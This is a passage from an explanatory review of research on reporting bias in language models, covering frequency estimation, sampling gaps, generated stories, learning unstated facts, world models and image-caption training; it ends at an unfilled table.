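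*OptimismBench* (2026) asked about everyday matters, such as whether someone will keep up an exercise routine. On health habits, GPT-5.4-mini was about 20 percentage points too optimistic and Claude Sonnet 10 points too pessimistic. Question topic explained only 1.4% of the variation in the models' bias. If the models had simply learned a bias from similar web text, they would probably err in the same direction on the same topics. Differences in how developers later trained the models are a likelier cause, although the benchmark doesn't isolate their effect.

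None of these studies includes the most direct test of reporting bias, which is to ask current models about events with very different reporting rates and check whether their errors follow the coverage. The 15 causes of death that Our World in Data compared with news coverage would be a good start. People overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides, according to research reviewed in *CogBias* (2026). A model may do better, because it could have learned the national death tables that are on the web. There is fairly good evidence that models are poor at estimating proportions, but little evidence that reporting bias is the reason.

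### Right when describing, wrong when producing

The frequencies in a model's output can differ from those it states when asked. One reason, which has little to do with what people write, is that a model may be unable to sample from a distribution it can describe. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

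The researchers found the same gap with real opinions. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American surveys as 100 people of varied age, sex, race, education, income and party, and separately estimate how the public had answered. To match the real survey, 46% of the simulated people's answers would have to change, compared with 22% for the direct estimate. Matching the simulated people more closely to the real respondents made no clear difference.

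Much of this comes from training after pretraining. OLMo 2's error on a set of artificial distributions rose at every later stage, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.44 at the end (0 is perfect). This makes sense if those stages reward one best answer, because a model that always gives that answer scores higher than one that varies its answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports the same gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it, and proposes rewarding models for groups of answers instead of single ones.

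How often a chatbot describes something a certain way is poor evidence of how common the chatbot estimates that to be. A model that describes bananas as yellow every time may still estimate correctly that some are green.

### Are models' stories still too dramatic?

Stories by recent models are mostly calmer than stories by people. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of human short stories, including 3,023 from the *New Yorker*. One version had only been pretrained, and the others had also gone through one, two or all three later training stages. A program labelled the emotion in each sentence. Later training reduced conflict and surprise and increased neutral sentences. It also made stories move from topic to topic in more even steps.

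Other studies had similar results. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories have tidier plots with fewer loose ends, and *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that the most frequent word in stories by GPT-4o mini was "heart". Details like the blood from the tap seem to come from an earlier generation of models.

Stories written by language models are unrepresentative in a new way. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four recent models for 20,000 stories, using prompts as plain as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

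Reporting bias cannot explain why the models write so often about lighthouses and characters named Elias, because both are rare in the training text too. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. Of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words most typical of the models' stories. These words were more common in the preference and reinforcement stages than in the example conversations. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content leaves lighthouse keepers as the safe choice.

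These studies compare AI fiction with human fiction, which is itself far more eventful than life. An AI story can have less conflict than one in the *New Yorker* and still contain more deaths than ordinary life. Finding out whether generated text over-represents dramatic events would require counting the deaths, crimes and accidents in it and comparing them with official figures, which none of these studies does.

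The closest thing to a test on ordinary life is *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025), which had a model write diaries of people's daily trips and compared them with a household survey. Overall, the diaries had about the right mix of purposes and means of transport, but were less accurate about how many trips each person made and when. The model was given census and land-use data, so the realistic mix doesn't show what it would have written without that data.

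## How can a model learn a fact that nobody states?

Writers rarely mention that bananas are yellow, yet the largest models of 2022 picked the usual colour of most single-colour objects. Some of that knowledge probably came from the few texts that state typical colours outright. But readers can also infer a lot from sentences written to make some other point.

### What sentences take for granted

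Gordon and Van Durme suggest four kinds of sentence that a program could search for general knowledge. The first kind contains a presupposition, something the writer takes for granted without stating it.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs |
| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks |
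| Disappointed expectation about time | "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least daily |
| Implied denial | "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches |
| Reference to an individual | "the man I met yesterday" | People meet other people |

Each inference can go wrong. "Both my cars are at the garage" has the same form as the sentence about legs, but most people don't own two cars. A cook may tell a guest with an allergy that the soup has no nuts, although few soups contain nuts. And people use "but" when something they feared didn't happen, as well as when something they expected didn't, so someone might naturally write "I dropped my phone, but it didn't break" even if most dropped phones survive. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) adds that presuppositions can introduce new information, and that some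 are false.

A model can correct some of these mistakes by learning from other sentences. Writers remark on a man with one leg but not on a man with one car, which suggests that having one leg is unusual and having one car is not. But reporting bias also affects what people mention in passing. Gordon and Van Durme note that text contains many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

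Even a correct inference of this kind usually gives only what is normal, not how common it is. The sentence about the glass would be equally natural if 60% of dropped glasses broke or if 95% did. That may be one reason why models have done better on typical colours than on proportions. (The sentence about sleep is more precise, since "in days" would be an odd complaint from someone who normally slept once a week.)

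Gordon and Van Durme had in mind a program that finds such sentences and turns them into rules. A language model has no separate step for this, but it can lower its pretraining loss by using the same information. For example, a model that connects dropping glasses with breaking them can give a higher probability to "didn't break" after "I dropped the glass, but it". In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme found that early models were very good at naming a thing from properties people associate with it. According to Shwartz and Choi, those models did better with properties like being an animal than with properties that people perceive, which appear less often in text.

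Shwartz and Choi also tried using disappointed expectations directly. In their test of causes and effects, a model chose between two outcomes by scoring sentences such as "As a result, she lost her appetite". They added sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", which should sound natural only if she would be expected to lose it. Accuracy fell by between one and six percentage points for four of the five models and rose by one point for the smallest GPT-2. The models often ignored the "not". One rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water, apparently because onions are associated with watering eyes. A model that cannot handle negation will learn little from sentences that depend on it, but these were small models from 2018 and 2019.

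### Books for people who don't know yet

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so books for very young children should leave out less. Romero and Razniewski (2022) tested this in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* with 496 books for children aged one to six. They searched the books and a large collection of web pages for simple statements that people had made about everyday things, such as "alligators are green". The children's books contained about one such statement per 390 words, and the web pages one per 2,060.

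Researchers trained BERT a little further on only two megabytes of text from children's books. BERT's suggestions for completing "Bears ___" included "Club" and "Town" before this training, and "eat", "walk" and "sleep" after it. The share of simple properties that BERT got right with its first guess rose from 9.1% to 10.6%, and on a second set of everyday facts it rose from 33% to 37%. On ConceptNet, an older collection with more awkwardly worded sentences, it fell slightly. Further training on ordinary web pages did worse than the children's books on most of these measures, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

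The gains are modest, and children's books have their own reporting bias. BERT's new suggestions for what bears do also included "sing", "dance" and "kiss".

### Putting scattered hints together

A fact may also follow from many documents that each contain only part of the evidence. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model reaches such a conclusion without the evidence or the reasoning in its context window. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. The model has to combine her birth year with the list of winners, and it probably never read the two together.

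The best-known test with many hints is by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 further on 25,225 short exchanges about how far and in what direction these cities were from known ones. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so each exchange revealed little about which city a code name stood for. When asked afterwards to identify the cities, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use the answer to work out what people eat there, giving the right dish an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were dishes from neighbouring countries.

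Another of their tasks is closer to estimating how common something is. The models saw single flips of weighted coins, then had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but were good enough to classify 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4 correctly.

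However, the coin task leaves out the hard part of reporting bias, because the training text recorded every flip in the sample, heads or tails. If the text had left out half of the tails, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time would have come up heads in 82% of the records. The model could not have distinguished it from a fully reported coin that lands heads 82% of the time. Combining hints helps when the fact affects what people write in a way the model can learn, as a city's position affects its distances to other cities.

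It is also unclear how much of this counts as discovery. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated several such experiments on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They found that the extra training often did little more than add one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which they suggest steers it towards a concept it already has. On this account, the model in the city experiment used the distances only to learn that "City 50337" is another name for Paris, a place it had already read about millions of times. A model may have no existing concept for an unwritten fact. But GPT-3.5 also learned to compute and describe functions like x + 883, which it had probably not seen often, so a model can apparently learn a new number that fits a familiar pattern.

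In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) later found other limits. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots and then showed it sample replies. It reliably recognised the chatbot that always answers in German, but not the one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers. It named the third chatbot, which prefers words beginning with vowels, less often after seeing that chatbot's replies than before seeing any.

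Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that models could recall who someone's closest friend was and, separately, when that friend was born, but still be unable to answer immediately when a question combined the two facts. The models recalled 97% of the single facts but could combine them only for people who had appeared in such combined contexts during pretraining. This was a controlled experiment, however, and Evans lists 2025 results in which recent commercial models combine two or three facts without writing out any steps.

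A model can combine facts more easily when it writes out the steps. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model might work out where Oasis first played by recalling that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that put on new bands. But they think reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored, and helps them less to derive new ones.

### Removing the statements

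Researchers can also test whether models need explicit statements by deleting those statements from the training data and training again. For example, they could delete sentences that name both Warsaw and Poland, since those are the most likely to say that Warsaw is the capital.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on a copy without the sentences that name both halves of a fact. They also removed sentences that named only one half, unless that half was a very common name such as France. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy on 3,221 facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

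The first model knew about 660 of the facts. The second missed 261 of these but got about 160 others right, so the small difference between their totals understates the loss. The new correct answers came partly from weaker competition among the answer options. With Warsaw gone, for instance, the model could choose Prague for the Czech Republic. The second model still got about 400 of the original 660 right, but it may not have inferred them all from hints. It could have picked a typical answer for that kind of multiple-choice question, and the filter may have missed some sentences that used other names.

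Two other experiments found that models often still get facts right after this kind of deletion. In *Rewriting History* (2025), models trained without the paired mentions were still 31 to 67 percentage points more accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Removing every mention of the people and places involved stopped the learning completely. The researchers edited only part of the training text, so the models could have seen the paired mentions earlier in training. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Persian text. The model still got many facts right in Persian without the sentences that paired the two names, so the researchers relied mainly on a stricter test that removed mentions of the subject. However, the model had already learned some of the facts from English.

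The clearest evidence that indirect hints matter comes from grammar, where "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself". For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, estimated which of the other sentences had influenced the model most, and retrained the model without the top 60,000. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. However, Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study in which models learned made-up words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. A particular unwritten fact may also be hinted at in only a few sentences, whereas a grammatical pattern recurs in thousands.

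### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Some researchers have argued that a model can't learn certain things from text, however many hints the text contains. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to answer in place of one of the speakers after cutting the cable.

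Small talk goes well. Then the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult that she has invented and asks how it worked. Later she writes that a bear is attacking, that she has only some sticks, and that she needs to know what to do. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail her, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and what speakers use them to convey, which generally concerns things outside language.
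2. A model trained only on text receives the words without those things.
3. Nobody can work out the relation from the words alone.

Philosophers who think a word's meaning is largely its role in talk and reasoning would reject the first premise. The second premise describes pretraining on text fairly well, but not every chatbot, since developers also train models on images and on tasks that a computer checks. Bender and Koller limit their claim to text alone and accept that text paired with something else, such as programs with tests, could teach more.

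A map illustrates why the third premise is plausible for the link between the word "coconut" and actual coconuts. Someone who has a table of all the distances between a thousand unnamed towns can draw a map of them, but can't tell from the table which way is north, whether the map is a mirror image, or which dot is Paris. GPT-3.5 could identify Paris only because it already knew where the other cities were, and the octopus has no such knowledge to start from.

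However, a model may not need that link to give correct information. Someone who asks in writing whether coconuts float can already tell which things are coconuts. The model needs only the relation between coconuts and floating, which text can contain. Bender and Koller could therefore be right about meaning but wrong about which questions a model will fail.

The bear example also shows how much the amount of text matters. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help and got useless replies. Current chatbots give ordinary advice about bears, but they were trained on many accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus has overheard only two people. The catapult example is a fairer test because nobody has written about it before. It requires working out new consequences from familiar facts. Models can sometimes do this, and they do it more reliably when they reason in writing first.

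### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example in a January 2022 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," and concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

Physics exercises about a block resting on a moving cart explain why a cup travels with the table it sits on, and they cover the case where friction is too weak and the block slides. It is therefore almost certainly false that no text explains this fact. Even without an explanation, a model could learn the fact from sentences that imply it. For example, "She slid the table over slowly so the coffee wouldn't spill" makes sense only if the cup travels with the table.

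Later models do answer the question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 handled this sort of problem easily a year after the interview. That refutes LeCun's prediction about language models as people use them. It is weaker evidence about learning from text alone, because OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images too, and because transcripts of the interview may have been in its training data. One everyday example also isn't enough to show how well models understand physical objects in general, or whether they can learn things that are hard to put into words.

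### What people born blind learn from language

People born blind are a partial comparison for language models, because they learn much of what they know about how things look from what other people say. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults to sort and rank animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

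This was surprising, because colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to describe. If blind people had simply remembered descriptions like "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their mistakes suggested that they worked out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. That works well for skin texture, since a bat is a mammal and mammals have fur, but you can't work out an animal's colour from knowing that it's a mammal.

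Markus Ostarek and colleagues replied that sighted people's language isn't much help with typical animal colours. They based this on statistics of which words occur together in large text collections. This fits reporting bias, since people may not mention a colour even when it is easy to name. Kim, Elli and Bedny answered that language does help blind people learn about appearance, but not through such word statistics.

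Kim and colleagues found a similar split in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations.

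These adults, then, had learned more from language about why things have the colours they do than about which particular colours things have. Large language models may learn particular colours more easily, because they read far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. The comparison also somewhat overstates what text alone can teach about animals, because people born blind can touch a cat, hear how big a dog is and ask a question when something puzzles them.

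## What picture of the world does a model form from text?

The blind adults in Kim and colleagues' studies had learned more from language than a list of colours. Researchers ask whether language models also learn something more general than separate facts. They call this a world model, meaning the internal representation a model uses to predict how things are and what would happen. A street map is a simple example, because it lets someone find another way when a road is closed instead of only repeating routes they have memorised.

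Text that over-reports some things and omits others could give a model either of two pictures of the world. In the first, only the frequencies are wrong. The model correctly represents what planes and cars are and what happens when they crash, but overestimates how often planes crash. The second is a patchwork of local rules that work on subjects the training text covers heavily but fail on those it rarely mentions. A user could correct wrong frequencies by supplying the right figures, but would have trouble predicting where the rules will fail.

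### What would count as evidence

Correct predictions are good evidence of a world model only if a model without one would get them wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A harder test uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A model that keeps track of the board should allow the same moves after both.

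Internal states that track real structure are a second kind of evidence. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read a quantity from those numbers. To probe for latitude, a researcher would:

1. Give the model the names of thousands of places and record the numbers that one layer produces for each.
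2. Use most of the places to find a formula that turns the numbers into a latitude, usually by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results.
3. Apply the formula to the remaining places and compare the results with their true latitudes.

If a formula fitted to a model's internal states for some places also predicts the latitude of the remaining places, those states contain information about latitude. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from the internal states of models trained only on text. Gurnee and Tegmark later did the same for places and dates. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that chronological and geographic order can be recovered without training a probe.

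In models' internal states, the months form a circle, historical dates lie along a curve and places lie on a curved sheet. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves, for simple models of word use, that such shapes follow from the statistics of text. For example, the words people use with "January" are more like those they use with "February" than those they use with "July", so similarity of use can put the months in order.

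A probe can succeed by using word associations rather than a map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried probes on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers calculated from the words that appear near each word, and found information about longitude there too. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many such associations into a fair estimate of longitude.

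A probe also cannot show that a model uses the information the probe extracts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the same internal states may yield several different descriptions of a situation, and a probe cannot show which of them affects the output. To find out, researchers have to edit those states and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

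### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models' predictions about everyday events. They gave each model pairs of short sentences and checked which sentence in each pair it gave a higher probability. The models ranged from BERT to MPT, which has 30 billion parameters, and had only been pretrained. People rated the same sentences on a scale from 1 to 7.

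| Type of pair | Example | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and (mostly) impossible | The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98% | 100% |
| Typical and less typical | The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 86–93% | 99% |
| Likely and unlikely | The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84% | 95% |

People have a perfect score in the first row partly because the researchers excluded raters who did not rate the possible sentences at least one point above the impossible ones. But the models' scores still fall far more than people's between the first row and the last. Larger models did better on the likely and unlikely pairs, though even MPT did not close the gap.

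Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nannies tutor boys 1,000 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but that people are 500 times as likely to write about it when a boy tutors his nanny. Text would then mention the usual event only twice as often as the unusual one. But impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, never happen, so people almost never write about them outside fiction and jokes, however remarkable they would be.

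The study doesn't directly test this explanation by comparing the models' scores with counts of how often people write about each event. One of its simpler comparison programs comes close, by measuring how strongly a large text collection associates each verb with its subject and object. The program chose the possible event 66% of the time, but did no better than chance on the likely and unlikely pairs. Reporting bias predicts this result, although the program would also fail if people had hardly written about these combinations.

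A rule about verbs could also explain much of the pattern. Only people and organisations buy things, and a model can learn this from thousands of sentences about buying without learning much about laptops. This kind of rule can't distinguish nannies from boys, because both are people.

On either explanation, these models were better at judging what can happen than what usually happens, which supports the view that their picture of the world has a sound structure but wrong frequencies. They also gave similar scores to active and passive versions of a sentence, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.93, which supports the same view. When the researchers replaced the words with near-synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer"), the correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because a rare word lowers a sentence's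 probability whatever the sentence describes. But it also suggests that the models had learned about particular wordings as well as about events.

Models can even fail to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo all did worse than chance at this. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", presumably because brakes are more closely associated with cars. Kauf and colleagues' laptop sentences contain the same words in both versions, so this kind of association could not mislead the models there. The brake result favours the view that a model's picture of the world is a patchwork, at least as measured by the probabilities it gives to sentences. A current chatbot would probably answer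 correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

### What text conveys about the senses

People seldom describe how it feels to lift a cup or climb stairs, so a picture of the world formed from text should be weak on such things. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings were for general properties, such as how good or bad a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Others were for how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, or through actions of five parts of the body.

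The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. A model did so in 16 of 28 comparisons for general properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six matches on senses and actions came from GPT-4. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad things are, but at 0.66 for how much people experience them through the hand and arm.

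Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models did worst on actions. People may describe movements less often than sights or feelings, which is a form of reporting bias, and more text about movement might help. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, a problem that would remain however much people wrote.

A model whose ratings match people's poorly may still have the relevant knowledge. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how visual things are had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08), though the model had very likely learned that people see rainbows and hear thunder. After the researchers trained it further on human ratings of English words, its overall agreement with people on a separate set of words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training it instead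 on ratings of Dutch words, which covered only the senses, raised its agreement in English to 0.58 and also improved its ratings for actions.

GPT-4o-mini probably already had much of the relevant information and learned from the ratings how people use the rating scale. A few thousand ratings could hardly have taught it what so many other things look and feel like. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, which also fits this explanation.

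More recent models also do better when asked directly about the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list properties or situations that come to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models listed more associated words than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. But when the models rated words on scales that named a specific sense or feeling, the best came within about 0.1 of the agreement between people. These results favour the view that the structure of the models' picture of the world is sound, since the models had much of the information but used it in different proportions from people when writing freely.

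### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Researchers can more easily check whether a model's picture of the world is coherent when they know everything about that world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models only on taxi journeys through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering between intersections. Both chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time.

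The models did much worse on harder tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations for both. The model trained on wandering got this right about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes about a tenth of the time. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 10% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys from 99% to 6%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the wandering model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

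In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the wandering model's internal states and found an accurate map after all. They identified a pattern of numbers for each intersection, then edited the model's position by subtracting one intersection's pattern and adding another's. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials. Adding the pattern for a random intersection worked only 8% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the patterns to choose its turns.

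The model made these mistakes because it lost its place on the map. The patterns for 4,516 intersections share a limited set of internal dimensions, so they overlap. On long journeys still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and another can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

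The researchers could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from the internal states of the model trained on shortest routes, compared with 99.6% for the wandering model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues had used their own probe on a shortest-route model and identified the right intersection in 91% of examples, so the results depend heavily on how researchers build and score a probe.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits accurately also learns the law of gravity. Their model learned from the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems and predicted later positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended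 only on the mass of one body, whereas Newton's law uses both masses and the distance between them.

The researchers describe what the model had learned as "piecemeal heuristics", which is close to the idea of a patchwork. The experiment shows that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the model's picture of orbits was incoherent, because Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without Newton's law. The model may have learned the shapes of orbits well without representing forces.

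### Is ordinary text more like wandering or like shortest routes?

The choice of training journeys made the biggest difference to the taxi models. Drivers who always take the shortest route avoid many legal turns, so their recorded journeys leave those turns out. Random journeys cover them much more evenly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificially generated games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games, in which good players avoid many legal moves, did badly.

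People's writing is selective too, which makes a patchwork more likely. But unlike taxi records, it also contains explanations. Atlases list which countries share a border, and physics textbooks state Newton's law, so a model that learns from them doesn't have to work out every rule from examples. It is therefore more plausible that a model learns the right structure with the wrong frequencies for subjects that people explain as well as tell stories about, and a patchwork for unusual combinations that people neither explain nor describe.

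Explanations do not guarantee a coherent picture, though. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues after each set. GPT-4 is now old, and this result may not hold for current models.

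Rewording a question could help distinguish the two readings in a current model. If the model has the wrong frequency for plane crashes, its estimates should be too high in every wording. If it has a patchwork, its errors should change with the wording, and some wordings should get the right answer.

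## Do images and more data supply what words omit?

A photograph of a fruit bowl shows that the bananas are yellow, even if nobody writes it down. Training on pictures as well as text, as developers now do with most leading chatbots, could therefore help correct reporting bias. But these vision-language models usually learn what a picture shows from the words that come with it.

CLIP, an early image-text model that is still widely used, learns to match pictures with their captions. It turns each picture and caption in a batch into a list of numbers, and learns to make each picture's numbers most similar to its own caption's. Other models, such as GPT-4o, learn to write text about a picture. In both cases, training rewards a model only for noticing what helps it match or write the text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that someone posting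 a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". A model can match the first caption to its picture without counting the people.

### What pictures added in early models

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that images help. The team took the typical colours, shapes and materials of things from photographs in which people had labelled the objects. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour in the photo labels matched Paik and colleagues' human ratings 80% of the time, compared with 36% for the most common colour in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's most common colour for penguins was blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

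They then tested what models had learned about these properties, using sentences without pictures. BERT, trained only on text, gave the usual colour 51% of the time. Oscar and CLIP, both trained on captioned images, gave it 63% and 64% of the time. For materials, BERT scored 51% and the other two 63%. For shapes, the gain was only about two points. On a separate test of relative size, Oscar did no better than BERT. That may be because a photograph shows how much of the frame something fills, which depends on its distance from the camera.

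Some of the improvement came from the captions. Zhang and colleagues trained a new version of BERT on Oscar's captions without the pictures. It matched the human colour ratings better than ordinary BERT, though not as well as Oscar. Presumably, people describe how things look more often in captions than elsewhere. Larger versions of the models were not consistently better, and all the models still matched Wikipedia's colour counts more closely than they matched people's ratings.

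### Four things that captions leave out

Colour is a favourable case, because a model that has learned "black" from pictures of shoes can apply it to a horse. Kamath and colleagues looked for content that transfers less easily, since "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". They used Grice's maxims and later work on how people communicate to predict four kinds of content that captions would omit:

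- Spatial relations: people write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" makes the cat seem more important and doesn't make clear whose left the writer means.
- Counts: counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers care about the exact number.
- Negation: readers would wonder why a caption for a cat and a dog said "there are no parrots". Negative sentences also take longer to understand.
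- Time: if a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to say that the ball will fall, and the writer may not know what else happened next.

The researchers checked these predictions by searching several collections of training text for words such as "left of", "not", "before" and "three". They read 100 of the matches for each kind of content in each collection to exclude false matches like "jeans under $25". LAION contains about two billion captions from the web, and COCO contains captions written by paid annotators. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open vision-language models whose training text the researchers could examine. The table gives the estimated percentage of entries with each kind of content.

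| Training text | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, so all four kinds are rare by comparison. The figures for spatial relations cover only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so they miss captions that use "behind" or "next to". Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, and the shares alone can't show whether that is too few to learn from.

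### Do models fail where captions are silent?

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests in which a model chooses the right description of a picture:

- 412 photos of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other.
- 507 pictures of between two and ten things to count.
- 800 pictures with four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of them true.
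- 200 pictures of a moment either before or after some event.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The CLIP models are open reproductions that learned only from LAION.

| Model | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time |
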